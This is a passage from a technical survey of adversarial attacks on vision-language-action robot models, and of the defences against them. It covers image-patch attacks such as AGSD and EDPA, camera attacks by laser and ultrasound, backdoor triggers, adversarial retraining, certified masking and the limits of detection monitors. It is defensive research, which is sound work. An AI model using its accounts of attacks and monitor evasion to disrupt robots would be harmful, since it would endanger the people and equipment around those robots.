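With Xu and colleagues' figures for EDPA, this is 1.5/(1.5 + 34.2), or about 4%.

### An attack that the training missed

*Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) introduces a patch attack, Attention-Guided Semantic Disruption (AGSD), that defeats this defence. AGSD disturbs the embeddings much as EDPA does, but it also makes the part of the model that produces actions attend more to the patch. The patch covers 5% of the image, and the optimisation includes random rotations, positions and lighting so that a printed copy will also work.

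Under the AGSD patch attack, OpenVLA failed every episode. After Xu and colleagues' retraining, it still failed 96.6% of episodes, although the same retraining had reduced the failure rate under EDPA to 66%. Protection against one patch attack is therefore weak evidence of protection against another, even when both target the same encoder.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues' own retraining also changes only the visual encoder. A frozen copy of the original model sees the clean image, and the model in training learns to match it in three ways:

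- The embedding of each cell should point in the same direction as in the frozen copy. This protects clean performance.
- The action-producing part of the model should spread its attention over the image as the frozen copy does.
- In regions relevant to the instruction, such as the gripper and the target object, the similarities between cells should stay the same.

The second requirement provides most of the protection against AGSD. Removing it raised the failure rate under attack on Spatial from 17.0% to 87.5%. Without the first requirement, the failure rate on clean images rose from 14.4% to 31.6%.

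| OpenVLA's average failure rate | Original | Xu and colleagues' retraining | Zhang, Yin and colleagues' retraining |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No patch | 23.2% | 26.8% | 23.5% |
| UADA | 97.3% | 78.3% | 26.8% |
| UPA | 97.4% | 61.4% | 26.0% |
| EDPA | 100% | 65.8% | 27.4% |
| AGSD | 100% | 96.6% | 28.6% |

For the AGSD result in the last column, Zhang, Yin and colleagues recomputed the patch against the retrained model, which makes the result much stronger evidence than a test with old patches. They kept the same attack objective, though, and an attacker who looked for a new weakness might do better. The paper doesn't report recomputing the other attacks. It also doesn't specify which patches the training used, so it is unclear which attacks were new to the model.

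In this comparison, Xu and colleagues' retraining raises the failure rate on clean episodes by 3.6 percentage points, more than twice their own estimate. The retrained model's clean results are the same in both papers, so the difference comes from the original model, which failed 20.8% of clean Goal episodes here and 26.9% in Xu and colleagues' test.

Retraining gives results comparable with the best image repair. Under EDPA, the masking defence in *Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* raised OpenVLA's success to 62%, compared with a clean rate of 68%. With the new retraining, success reached 73%, compared with a clean rate of 77%. A defence without an alarm can therefore come about as close to clean success as one with an alarm, but the experiments placed their patches differently, so the gap doesn't show that retraining is better.

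Zhang, Yin and colleagues also ran three tasks on a physical arm, with 100 trials per task in each condition. The robot succeeded in 72.0% of trials without a patch and 23.0% with a printed AGSD patch in view. With the patch in view, success rose to 40.7% after Xu and colleagues' retraining and 65.0% after the new method. Every policy faced the same printed patch, so these trials don't include an attacker who adapts to the retrained model. The printed patch was weaker than the simulated one, which may be why Xu and colleagues' retraining helped more on the arm than in simulation. The paper doesn't report how often the retrained policies succeeded on the arm without a patch.

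### Reusing an update learned on other tasks

Many VLA models have a separate version for each group of tasks, and retraining every version takes a lot of compute. In *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked whether retraining on some tasks could protect a model specialised for others. Several of them also worked on *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning*, so the two papers are not fully independent.

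The method treats the effect of retraining as something that can be copied. If θ_i holds the visual encoder's parameters for task group i, and θ_i^R holds them after adversarial fine-tuning, the update is:

Δ_i = θ_i^R − θ_i

Adding Δ_i to another model's encoder transfers the change. Both encoders must have the same architecture and have been specialised from the same starting point, so that each parameter plays a similar role in both.

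With one update this is only addition. With several, the obvious choice is to average them, but averaging shrinks the result when the updates point in different directions. Two arrows of length 10 at right angles have an average of length 7.1. The updates from Spatial and Object were nearly at right angles (their cosine similarity was 0.09), and averaging cut the typical length from 10.6 to 7.8. Zhang, Yang and colleagues therefore keep the direction of the average, Δ̄, and restore its length:

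**Δ_SN = Δ̄ × (average length of the Δ_i)/(length of Δ̄)**

Here the factor is 10.6/7.84, or about 1.35. Calculating it requires no attacked images from the new task and no further training.

The main test used OpenVLA-OFT, with updates learned on Spatial and Object and then added to the separate models for Goal and Long. EDPA patches covered part of each camera view. In the "fixed" columns, the attacker computed the patches against the original model. In the "recomputed" columns, the attacker optimised them for another 50,000 steps against each defended model. All figures are success rates over 500 episodes.

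| Update added to the target model | Goal, no patch | Goal, fixed | Goal, recomputed | Long, no patch | Long, fixed | Long, recomputed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 97.2% | 22.2% | 22.2% | 93.2% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Spatial only | 93.0% | 87.2% | 72.6% | 90.2% | 68.6% | 34.6% |
| Plain average | 94.6% | 76.6% | 61.4% | 90.4% | 62.0% | 28.6% |
| Rescaled average | 97.2% | 95.4% | 81.2% | 92.4% | 79.4% | 46.6% |
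| Retrained on its own tasks | 96.4% | 96.2% | 85.4% | 92.6% | 85.2% | 43.8% |

A single update taken from other tasks helps a great deal. The rescaled average of such updates does nearly as well as retraining on the target tasks, and on Long under recomputed patches, the results are too close to tell which is better.

The recomputed columns matter more for security. With Xu and colleagues' form of retraining (the last row), the success rate on Long falls from 85.2% to 43.8% when the attacker adapts. The defence is still valuable, since the undefended model completes only 10% of tasks, but about 55% of the gain measured with old patches disappears.

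These tests may also explain why two papers report different success rates for the same defence. Zhang, Yang and colleagues found that OpenVLA retrained with Xu and colleagues' method completed 60.4% of Goal tasks under EDPA, whereas Xu and colleagues reported 26.1% (a 73.9% failure rate). Zhang, Yang and colleagues used fixed patches in that comparison. If Xu and colleagues recomputed theirs, that could explain the gap, but so could differences in training.

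Rescaling factors of 1.25 and 1.41 gave results within about 5 points of those for 1.35. But a factor of 2, which simply adds the two updates together, lowered success under fixed patches to 74.2% on Goal and 54.4% on Long, and lowered clean success on Long from 93.2% to 76.8%.

The drop in clean success also varied between models. With the rescaled average, π0's success under attack on Long rose from 32.8% to 71.4%, but its clean success fell from 81.0% to 75.8%. OpenVLA lost 4.8 points on clean Goal episodes. These tests used fixed patches.

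### A transferred update carries its blind spots

Transferring an update does not widen the range of attacks it covers. Zhang, Yang and colleagues tested this on OpenVLA by building the rescaled average from two kinds of retraining: Xu and colleagues' method ("EDPA training") and the method that keeps the model's attention in place ("attention training").

| Source of the transferred update | Goal, EDPA | Goal, AGSD | Long, EDPA | Long, AGSD |
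|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| EDPA training | 59.2% | 2.0% | 27.4% | 0.8% |
| Attention training | 72.4% | 71.8% | 44.0% | 43.2% |

An operator who used the first update and tested it only against EDPA would conclude that the robot was reasonably well protected, but the robot would fail almost every time with an AGSD patch on the table.

The physical trials used π0 on four tasks, with 100 trials per task in each condition. Each task's model received updates learned on two other tasks. A printed EDPA patch cut average success from 68.0% to 20.3%, and the combined, rescaled update raised it to 45.8%. Retraining on the target task reached 48.5%, but the difference could be due to chance. A single transferred update reached only 27.5%, so combining and rescaling mattered more here than in simulation. On the longest task, the combined update raised success from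 12% to 40%, compared with 56% without a patch. The attacker did not recompute the printed patches against the protected models.

### Training against many kinds of disturbance

Training on more kinds of disturbance can widen a defence's coverage. *RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 disturbances on LIBERO: five to the robot's actions, six to its camera images, three to its surroundings and three to the wording of the instruction. The disturbances, which included dead pixels, a rotated camera, a push on the arm and an unusually worded request, were mostly accidents rather than attacks.

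The training has two parts. The first adds small errors to the demonstrated actions, choosing the errors that the model handles worst. The second disturbs the inputs and trains the model to produce the same actions as before. It doesn't pick the disturbances evenly, because a model can become very good at ignoring easy ones and remain weak against the rest. At training step n, it picks the disturbance i with the highest value of:

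r_i + √(ln n / n_i)

Here r_i is how much the disturbance has recently increased the model's error, and n_i is how often training has used it. The first term favours the most harmful disturbances, and the second makes sure training keeps returning to those it has rarely used.

Retraining with this selection raised π0's average success across the 17 disturbances from 62.6% to 76.6%. Training with only the second part and randomly chosen disturbances gave an average of 61.8%, slightly worse than no retraining. Clean success barely changed with the full method, from 96.0% to 95.5%. On OpenVLA, average success under disturbance rose from 34.4% to 47.6%.

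The gains behind these averages were very uneven. With a tenth of the pixels dead, π0's success rose from 20.8% to 93.8%. With a constant error in every action, it rose only from 23.0% to 42.3%, and with a push on the arm, which the training had not included, from 37.1% to 40.8%. A retrained model can learn to act correctly despite image noise, but it can correct for an unexpected push only after the push has moved the arm.

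Doubling the limit from 0.03 to 0.06 on the action errors used in training left average success under action disturbances at about 53%, but lowered clean success from 95.5% to 93.9%.

On a physical arm with only 25 demonstrations per task, the retrained model beat π0 by 65.6 points under disturbance. Part of this gap was probably due to the shortage of demonstrations, because on one task the gap shrank from 55 points with 25 demonstrations to 30 with 100.

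Guo and colleagues searched for worst-case errors only during training. They tested the retrained model on fixed kinds of noise and did not recompute an attack against it. The results support the claim that the model is robust to accidental noise, but they do not show how it would perform against an optimised patch.

### Lasers, projectors and ultrasound

In *Phantom Menace*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2026) retrained models against attacks on the camera hardware. An attacker can blind the sensor with a laser, project a false image, or cut up the picture with electromagnetic interference. Ultrasound can make a camera's stabiliser blur the image. Lu and colleagues recorded or modelled the visible effects of six such attacks and added them to LIBERO images at three strengths. They then trained four models with 30% of the data attacked, choosing the attack and its strength at random.

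The table averages success over the four suites and, for the attacked columns, over all six camera attacks at medium strength.

| Model | No attack, before → after | Attacked, before → after |
|---|---:|---:|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% → 73.7% | 27.7% → 50.9% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% → 96.4% | 86.6% → 95.8% |
| π0 | 94.2% → 91.8% | 89.5% → 91.9% |
| π0-FAST | 85.5% → 85.8% | 82.0% → 84.2% |

Lu and colleagues describe the loss on clean images as about 3%, which fits only OpenVLA. Retraining helped more where the attack had reduced success more. Ultrasound blur reduced OpenVLA's success to almost zero, and retraining raised it to 44%. Models that already coped well with the attacks gained little.

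Retraining also needs the image to contain enough information, because a better encoder can't recover an object's position if the image doesn't show it. When interference cut up the image and joined the pieces wrongly, retraining raised OpenVLA's success on Object only from 0.6% to 3.4%, and success on Long stayed at zero.

The retrained models were tested on the same six attacks used in training, so the experiment doesn't measure protection against attacks outside that set. The attack patterns were fixed and didn't depend on the model. Lu and colleagues didn't search for new settings that would do the most harm to the retrained models, and they didn't defend against their two microphone attacks.

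Without retraining, π0 completed all ten trials on a real arm when there was no attack, but only 11 of 60 under the six camera attacks. In simulation, its success rate under the same attacks at medium strength was 89.5%. Lu and colleagues did not test the retrained models on the arm, so retraining could help more or less there than it did in simulation, where the gains were small.

### What training costs

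Retraining adds no computing time while the robot runs, because the model keeps its size and structure. *RobustVLA* takes about 11 seconds of computing per episode, the same as π0. BYOVLA, a defence that finds and edits distracting parts of the image at run time, takes about 50 times as long and raised average success under the 17 disturbances only from 62.6% to 64.0%.

Retraining requires extra computation before the policy is deployed. Zhang, Yang and colleagues used 50,000 training steps for each model they retrained by Xu and colleagues' method. Transferring an update saves those steps for the target model, but someone must train the source models first. Guo and colleagues used 30,000 steps, each with several extra gradient calculations to find the worst action errors and pixel changes. A new kind of attack may require more retraining.

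Lower clean success is the other cost. The table sets it against the gains under attack, using the break-even formula.

| Defence, model and attack | Clean loss in points | Gain under attack in points | Break-even share of attacked episodes | Attack recomputed? |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Xu and colleagues, OpenVLA, EDPA | 1.5 | 34.2 | 4% | Not stated |
| Zhang, Yin and colleagues, OpenVLA, AGSD | 0.3 | 71.4 | 0.3% | Yes |
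| Zhang, Yang and colleagues, OpenVLA-OFT on Goal and Long, EDPA | 0.4 | 47.8 | 0.8% | Yes |
| Zhang, Yang and colleagues, π0 on Long, EDPA | 5.2 | 38.6 | 12% | No |
| Guo and colleagues, π0, 17 disturbances | 0.5 | 14.0 | 3% | No |
| Lu and colleagues, OpenVLA, camera attacks | 2.9 | 23.2 | 11% | No |
| Lu and colleagues, π0, camera attacks | 2.4 | 2.5 | 49% | No |

The smallest break-even shares are the least certain, because a clean loss of 0.3 or 0.4 points could easily be due to chance. If Zhang, Yin and colleagues' true clean loss were 2 points, the break-even share would be nearly 3% instead of 0.3%.

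The formula can also quantify the effect of poor attack coverage. Xu and colleagues' retraining raises success by about 3.5 points under AGSD, and lowers it on clean episodes by about 3.6 points relative to Zhang, Yin and colleagues' baseline. If every attacker used AGSD, that retraining would raise overall success only if more than half of all episodes were under attack.

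## Architectures and certified masking that need no alarm

Retraining changes a model's parameters but keeps its structure. Without relying on an alarm, an operator can also choose a model with a different structure, or run the same model on many masked copies of each image and pick an action on which the outputs agree.

### Three designs under the same attacks

In the same paper as their halting monitor, Trinh and colleagues compared three models trained on LIBERO. OpenVLA-OFT maps an image to an action in a single pass. DeepThinkVLA writes out a plan before it acts. RD-VLA passes its internal activations through the same block of layers 12 times before it acts, so its intermediate steps are lists of numbers that nobody can read as a plan.

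Each table entry is a success rate over 600 episodes. FGSM is a weaker version of PGD-10 that changes the image in one large step along the gradient instead of ten small ones.

| Condition | OpenVLA-OFT (single pass) | DeepThinkVLA (written plan) | RD-VLA (hidden loop) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No attack | 96.5% | 93.0% | 89.2% |
| Strong random (Gaussian) noise | 89.0% | 92.7% | 14.8% |
| FGSM, 8 brightness levels | 83.5% | 55.8% | 65.2% |
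| PGD-10, 4 brightness levels | 35.2% | 75.5% | 0.0% |
| PGD-10, 8 brightness levels | 18.2% | 49.8% | 0.0% |

RD-VLA did worst under noise and PGD-10. Its FGSM result is probably too favourable, because Trinh and colleagues computed the FGSM images against DeepThinkVLA and then tested RD-VLA on them.

The order of the other two models depends on the attack. Under random noise, the gap between them could be chance. PGD-10 did far more damage to OpenVLA-OFT than to DeepThinkVLA, but FGSM did more to DeepThinkVLA. Trinh and colleagues think this is because OpenVLA-OFT's error surface is strongly curved, so the direction that looks most harmful at the start soon stops being harmful. PGD-10 recalculates the direction after every small step and can follow the curve. An operator who tested only with FGSM would choose OpenVLA-OFT, which is weaker against PGD-10, the better attack.

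Replacing OpenVLA-OFT with DeepThinkVLA would raise success by 31.6 points under the stronger PGD-10 attack and lower it by 3.5 points on clean episodes, so the replacement would break even when about 10% of episodes were under attack. The gain is very uneven. On Spatial, DeepThinkVLA completed 63.3% of attacked episodes and OpenVLA-OFT completed 10.0%. On Long, they completed 18.0% and 11.3%, a difference that could be due to chance.

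### Changing the number of loops

A natural explanation for RD-VLA's weakness is that each pass through the loop magnifies the disturbance. If every pass multiplied it by L, twelve passes would multiply it by L¹². Trinh and colleagues estimated from the noise results that L would have to be about 1.19. At that value, going from 8 passes to 12 should double the action error (1.192⁴ ≈ 2.02).

They tested this by running the model with 4, 8 and 12 passes under PGD-10. The last column gives the average change in the action divided by the size of the change to the image.

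| Passes | Clean success | Success under PGD-10 | Amplification |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 | 72.8% | 0.0% | 48.7 |
| 8 | 88.0% | 0.0% | 48.7 |
| 12 | 89.2% | 0.0% | 49.0 |

Amplification rose by only 0.5% between 8 and 12 passes. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the weakness doesn't build up from pass to pass and probably comes from the visual encoder and the state the loop settles into.

Another of their measurements weakens this conclusion. Halving the attack's strength from 8 brightness levels to 4 changed the average action error by less than 2%, so the error was already close to its ceiling. Halving the amplification might therefore also have made no visible difference. Repeating the experiment with mild noise would be a better test. The experiment does show that running fewer passes does not defend this model, since success under attack was zero every time.

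### One model for each design

Trinh and colleagues tested only one model of each of the three designs, so their results can't establish how written plans or hidden loops affect robustness in general. The models also differ in size (about 7 billion, 3 billion and 0.5 billion parameters), training data and the way they produce actions. OpenVLA-OFT and RD-VLA use vision-language backbones from the same family, so the backbone probably doesn't explain the gap between them, but OpenVLA-OFT is 14 times larger.

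The most direct test of the written plan was to switch it off and leave the rest of DeepThinkVLA unchanged. Success under random noise went from 92.7% to 91.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and clean success barely changed, so the plan doesn't seem to be what protects this model from noise. The test didn't include PGD-10, so DeepThinkVLA's advantage under that attack could come from the plan, the visual encoder or the action decoder. Trinh and colleagues tried to add a second plan-writing model, but it completed no LIBERO tasks after training.

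The ranking also changes with the kind of disturbance. On LIBERO-Plus, RD-VLA lost far more success than the others when the lighting or background changed. The gap was much smaller when the robot started from an unusual position, with OpenVLA-OFT losing 57.5 points and RD-VLA losing 67.1. When Trinh and colleagues added strong noise directly to the actions, all three models completed fewer than 10% of their tasks.

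### The same patch attacks on other models

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *AttackVLA*, ran the same patch attacks on three other models. The table gives average failure rates on LIBERO.

| Attack | OpenVLA | SpatialVLA | π0-FAST |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| UADA | 100% | 39.5% | not run |
| UPA | 94.2% | 43.6% | not run |
| TMA | 100% | 54.7% | 24.8% |

They attribute the differences to how each model encodes actions. OpenVLA divides the range of each action number into 256 bins and predicts a bin, while π0-FAST uses a more complex encoding. UADA and UPA work only on models with bins, so they could not be run on π0-FAST. This is not evidence that π0-FAST is robust, because an attacker could write a new objective for it. The models also differ in other ways, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the encoding.

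Another problem is that these failures include tasks the model would have failed anyway, as *AttackVLA* acknowledges. The paper's backdoor experiments give a rough idea of how many. With no trigger in view, backdoored copies of SpatialVLA failed 39% to 43% of the time, about as often as SpatialVLA under UADA and UPA. Backdoored copies of π0-FAST failed 22% to 25% of the time, about as often as π0-FAST under TMA. Training on corrupted data may have made these copies less reliable than the originals, but the patches may have had little effect on either model, perhaps because the models are robust or because the attacks were poorly adapted to them.

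FreezeVLA, an attack that makes the robot stop moving, gives a clearer comparison because a robot rarely stays still for a whole episode by accident. It froze OpenVLA in 95.4% of trials, SpatialVLA in 73.3% and π0-FAST in 59.8%. The order is the same, but even the most robust of the three froze in more than half of its trials.

### Certified detection and certified recovery

Tests like these cover only the attacks that someone has tried. A certified defence has a proof that covers every attack within a stated limit. In image classification, certified detection guarantees an alarm whenever a patch changes the classifier's answer, and certified recovery guarantees the correct answer despite the patch.

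*ViP* (Li, Zhang and Xie, 2022) describes a simple method of certified detection. The defence slides a mask across the image, classifies the masked image at each position, and raises an alarm if the predictions differ. Suppose all the predictions agree on the clean image. If an attacker then adds a patch, at least one mask position hides it completely, so the prediction there stays the same. If the attacker changes any other prediction, it disagrees with that one and sets off the alarm.

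Recovery is harder, because the defence also has to work out which answer is right. With patches covering 2% of the image, *ViP* certified detection for 74.6% of images in the standard ImageNet photo dataset, but recovery for only 40.3%. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) certified recovery for 62.1% at the same patch size, with a clean accuracy of 83.9%. It uses two rounds of masks and works with any image classifier.

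Certified detection guarantees only an alarm, so whether a robot completes its task under attack still depends on how it responds to that alarm. Certified recovery instead gives the robot an action to carry out.

### A set of masks that covers any patch

*CertVLA* (2026) adapts PatchCleanser's approach to robot actions. It uses a fixed set of masks, at least one of which hides the whole patch wherever the patch is. So, unlike the masking defence in *Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, it doesn't have to find the patch.

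If the patch is at most P pixels wide and each mask is s pixels further along than the last, the masks must be wide enough to overlap. *PatchCURE* (2023) gives the condition for the mask width M:

**M ≥ P + s − 1**

In an image of 10 by 10 pixels with a patch of up to 2 by 2, masks 4 pixels wide can start 3 pixels apart, because the patch width plus the spacing minus one is 2 + 3 − 1 = 4. The masks cover columns 1–4, 4–7 and 7–10, and the same three ranges of rows, which makes nine masks. A patch in columns 3–4 lies under the left-hand masks, and one in columns 4–5 under the middle ones. Without the overlap, a patch could straddle the edge between two masks, and neither would hide it completely.

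A larger patch requires larger masks, which hide more of what the robot needs to see, or a denser grid, which takes more computation.

### Two rounds of masks

Any of the nine masks could be the one hiding the patch, so the defence tests each one with a second mask. It applies mask i and records the policy's action, A_i. It then adds each of the nine masks in turn as a second mask, mask j, and records the action A_ij. If every A_ij is close to A_i, the defence accepts mask i and the robot carries out A_i, which the policy chose from an image with only one mask in it.

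Suppose the patch is in the centre of the 10-by-10 image, where only the middle mask hides it. The gripper should move 2 cm to the right, but the patch makes the policy move it 6 cm to the left.

| First mask | Action with the first mask only | Action with the middle mask added | Action with any other mask added | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 6 cm left | 2 cm right | 6 cm left | Rejected |
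| Middle | 2 cm right | 2 cm right | 2 cm right | Accepted |

The proof relies on the middle mask. Masks overwrite pixels with fixed values, so with the middle mask applied, the image is the same as if there had been no patch. The attacker therefore can't influence any action the policy chooses from that image. An action chosen with the patch in view can pass only if it is close to one of these clean actions. This is true whatever the attacker's method or the patch's colours, even if the patch moves between queries to the policy.

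If no mask passes, the robot carries out the candidate with the smallest disagreement found, and the defence marks that query as uncertified. An episode counts as certified only if every query passes.

### How much disagreement to allow

PatchCleanser can require identical answers because a classifier chooses from a list of labels. Robot actions are continuous, and hiding part of an image usually changes them a little even without an attack. *CertVLA* therefore measures the gap between two action chunks. For each action number, it divides the difference by the largest possible difference from the starting value, then averages the results. If a number can range from −1 to 1 and changes from 0.2 to 0.5, that number contributes 0.3/1.2 = 0.25 to the average.

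Some pairs of masks hide more useful detail than others, so the defence divides each gap by Q_ij, the value that 95% of gaps for that pair stay below in clean episodes. Call the result z_ij. Mask i passes if z_ij is no more than a tolerance τ for every second mask j. The score of a whole episode is:

**S = max over queries of [min over i of (max over j of z_ij)]**

S is the smallest tolerance at which every query in the episode has at least one mask that passes. The researchers calculate S for a set of clean episodes and set τ so that S should exceed τ in at most a share α of new clean episodes, provided the new episodes resemble the old ones.

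In the main experiments α is 0.5, so up to half of all clean episodes may go uncertified. The share is so high partly because an episode loses its certificate if any query fails. If each query passed 99% of the time independently, an episode with 65 queries would pass only 52% of the time. A lower α would certify more episodes, but the tolerance would be looser, so the certificate would guarantee less.

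### From a consistent action to a completed task

The certificate guarantees that each action was close to one the policy would have chosen from the same position with the patch hidden by a mask, but not that the action was right. If the masks hide the mug, the policy may consistently choose a wrong action. Small permitted errors can also add up over an episode.

*CertVLA* needs a further assumption to show that consistent actions lead to completed tasks. This assumption, which it calls dual-mask rollout correctness, is that the robot completes the task in every episode where each action it carries out is within the tolerance of some clean action chosen with two masks in place. If this holds, every certified episode ends in success.

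This is a strong assumption, because it covers every path the robot could take within the tolerance, including the worst one an attacker could find. Trials with random masks can support it but can't prove it. Wu and colleagues' patch-removal experiment gives reason for caution, because errors caused by an adversarial patch did far more harm there than random errors of the same average size.

### Success under attack and on clean images

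The table gives average success on the four LIBERO suites. "Certified" counts episodes that were both successful and certified. The texture attack changes the surface of an object instead of adding a flat patch.

| Model | Patch, success | Patch, certified | Texture, success | Texture, certified |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenVLA, retrained on masked images | 94.0% | 82.5% | 70.3% | 56.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 94.0% | 94.0% | 78.0% | 76.8% |
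| π0 | 83.5% | 61.8% | 84.0% | 62.5% |
| π0.5 | 90.8% | 76.5% | 94.5% | 88.5% |

Success under the texture attack was much lower on Long for two models, at 37% for OpenVLA and 40% for OpenVLA-OFT. The certified figures don't test the assumption about completed tasks, because they exclude episodes that were certified but failed.

The OpenVLA result combines masking with retraining. Its 94% under attack is well above the 68% to 77% that OpenVLA achieved on clean images in other experiments, so the retraining must have improved the policy in general.

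These results have no undefended baseline, but other papers give a rough one. Without a defence, OpenVLA completes almost no tasks under optimised patches, so its gain is probably large. The gain for π0 may be small, because undefended π0 completed an average of 76% of tasks under the UPA-RFAS patch in Wang, Li and Xu's experiments, only about 7 points below the 83.5% here.

The results under attack also suggest how much the defence lowers clean success. The defence masks clean images in the same way, and the task should be no harder without a patch, so clean success is probably at least as high as success under attack. OpenVLA-OFT's 94% success under attack is within 3 points of its usual clean success. For π0, which completed about 92% of clean tasks in Wang, Li and Xu's experiments, the loss could be as much as 8 or 9 points.

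A physical arm running π0.5 succeeded in 9 of 10 trials without a patch, 4 of 10 with one, and 6 of 10 with the patch and the defence. Three of those six successes were certified. With so few trials, the improvement from 4 to 6 could easily be due to chance.

### The computing cost

With K masks, the defence may need one call to the policy for the unmasked image, K for the first round and K² for the second:

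**maximum calls = 1 + K + K²**

The nine masks in the example need up to 91 calls. An 8-by-8 grid, one of the settings tested in *CertVLA*, has 64 masks and needs up to 4,161. The defence usually needs fewer because it drops a mask as soon as a second mask disagrees with it, and stops once a mask passes. But even if the first mask passes, the 64-mask grid needs 66 calls.

OpenVLA-OFT's action chunks last 0.4 seconds in LIBERO, so fitting 66 calls into one chunk would leave about 6 milliseconds per call. The timings in *RECLAIM* imply that the original OpenVLA takes roughly 0.27 seconds per call. At that rate, 66 calls would take 18 seconds and 4,161 would take 19 minutes. Processing many masked images at once would reduce the total time, but a robot would need a great deal of computing power to run this defence without pausing.

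Image classification has methods that require less computation. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) needs only one round of masks, so the number of calls grows in proportion to K instead of K². *ViP* reduced the time for certified detection from 0.92 to 0.11 seconds per image by sliding a full-height band across the image instead of a square. With the smallest patches, this change lowered the share of images it could certify from 77.7% to 74.5%.

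### Attacks outside the limit

The proof covers a single connected image patch up to a fixed size, so it does not guarantee protection against PGD-10, the attack under which Trinh and colleagues' three models performed differently.

Two patches in different places also fall outside the limit. *ViP* extends certified detection to two patches with much larger masks, but the share of images it could certify fell from 77.7% with one small patch to 42.0% with two.

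A printed patch can exceed the size limit during an episode because its apparent width doubles when the camera's distance from it halves. A patch 38 pixels wide from 40 centimetres away is 76 pixels wide from 20, and a wrist camera moves closer to the table in almost every task. The defence cannot measure the patch, so it could keep marking queries as certified after the patch becomes too large for the proof to apply.

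## What a theory of these limits would have to contain

The proof behind certified masking covers every attack up to a stated size. The limits on monitors in the earlier experiments have weaker support. Some follow from how an experiment counts success, and others were measured on particular monitors. Only a few theorems, mostly from outside robotics, cover every monitor of some class.

### Where a limit comes from

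The halt-on-alarm rule produces a limit by counting every flagged episode as a failure. *Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) tested attacks on simulated control tasks and made the opposite assumption, that an attack did no damage in any episode the detector flagged. Neither rule tests a response to the alarm, and the second makes a detector look like a complete defence even if nobody has a working response.

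A measured limit applies only to the monitors that were tested. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) examined ten published methods for detecting manipulated inputs and found that many failed even when the attacker knew nothing about the defence. This is good evidence against those ten methods and a reason to doubt similar ones, but another method might work. The AUC of 0.493 for DeepThinkVLA's plan check is the same kind of evidence.

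To prove a limit for a class of monitors, a theory needs an assumption that applies to every monitor in that class. For example, if an attack leaves the distribution of everything the monitor observes unchanged, no monitor can detect the attack better than by guessing.

### The bound on plan-action consistency

Trinh and colleagues give one formal statement about monitors. Let φ be any score between 0 and 1 for how well a model's plan agrees with its action, and let φ̄ be the average score on clean episodes. They state that an attack on the camera image can separate the clean and attacked averages by at most:

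1 − φ̄

On 200 clean DeepThinkVLA episodes the average was 0.867, so the bound is 0.133. The largest measured shift, across single-step attacks and random noise, was 0.022.

The range of the score justifies only half of this statement. Because φ can't exceed 1, the attacked average can't rise more than 0.133 above 0.867. But the monitor detects falls, and the average could fall by as much as 0.867, to zero. Large falls happen when someone corrupts the plan directly. With the threshold at 0.7, the monitor flagged every episode in which the plan named a random object, so those episodes must have averaged less than 0.7, a fall of more than 0.167.

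Bounding the fall under image attacks requires a further assumption. Trinh and colleagues rely on their argument that the plan and the action drift together, but a shared source doesn't guarantee agreement. If the plan names the mug whenever some internal value is above 0, and the arm reaches for the mug only when that value is above 0.1, an attacker who sets the value to 0.05 makes the plan and the action disagree, although both depend on the same number. Proving that the average falls by at most 0.133 would require assuming that the attacked average stays above 0.734, which is the conclusion itself.

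The drift argument also fits this score poorly. Half of the score depends on whether the plan names the object in the instruction, and an image attack doesn't change the instruction. If the instruction named a mug and the attack made the robot both plan for and reach for a bowl, the plan and the action would agree, but the score would still fall.

Even a valid bound on averages wouldn't limit detection. If every clean episode scored 0.867 and every attacked episode scored 0.845, the averages would differ by only 0.022, but a threshold between them would separate the episodes without error. Trinh and colleagues call their statement descriptive and treat the measured AUCs as the evidence that counts, so the limit on this monitor is empirical.

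### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves a limit that covers every detector of a certain kind. The detector labels an input or rejects it. It is robust at distance ε if it labels the clean input correctly and, for every altered input within ε of it, either gives the correct label or rejects. Anyone who has such a detector can build a classifier that never rejects and is robust at distance ε/2:

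1. If the detector gives the input a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects the input, search within ε/2 for an input it accepts, and use the label of that one.

Suppose each input is a single number. A clean mug is 0 and a clean bowl is 10. The detector labels anything from −1 to 1 a mug and anything from 9 to 11 a bowl, and it rejects the rest. It is robust at ε = 8, because no change of 8 or less turns a clean mug into an accepted bowl or the reverse. If an attacker moves the mug to 4, the detector rejects it, and the classifier searches from 0 to 8. All the accepted inputs in that range are labelled "mug", so the classifier answers correctly. If the attacker moves the mug to 5, the search runs from 1 to 9 and finds both labels, so the guarantee fails.

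The general proof uses the same geometry. The attacked input is at most ε/2 from the clean one, and the accepted input is at most ε/2 from the attacked one. The accepted input is therefore within ε of the clean one, where a robust detector gives no wrong labels. The search always succeeds because the clean input is in range.

The search is impractical for a neural network, but it needs no extra training data, and Tramèr argues that a lack of data limits robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does. An extraordinary claim about detection therefore deserves as much doubt as the matching claim about classification. Tramèr checked 14 published detectors, and the results reported for 12 of them implied a classifier far better than any known. One was reported to have 75% robust accuracy at a distance of 2.9 on a standard set of small photographs. If so, a classifier should be able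 to reach the same accuracy at 1.45, where the best known one reached 30%.

Tramèr also proves the converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 yields a detector robust at ε. The detector rejects any input with a differently labelled neighbour within ε/2, so it also rejects more clean inputs.

Tramèr's construction responds to an alarm by replacing the flagged image with a nearby one that the detector accepts. The masking defence of Wang, Li and Xu similarly hides parts of the image until its alarm score drops. For a single decision, then, a detector that is robust in Tramèr's sense always offers an alternative to halting, if the defender has enough computing time.

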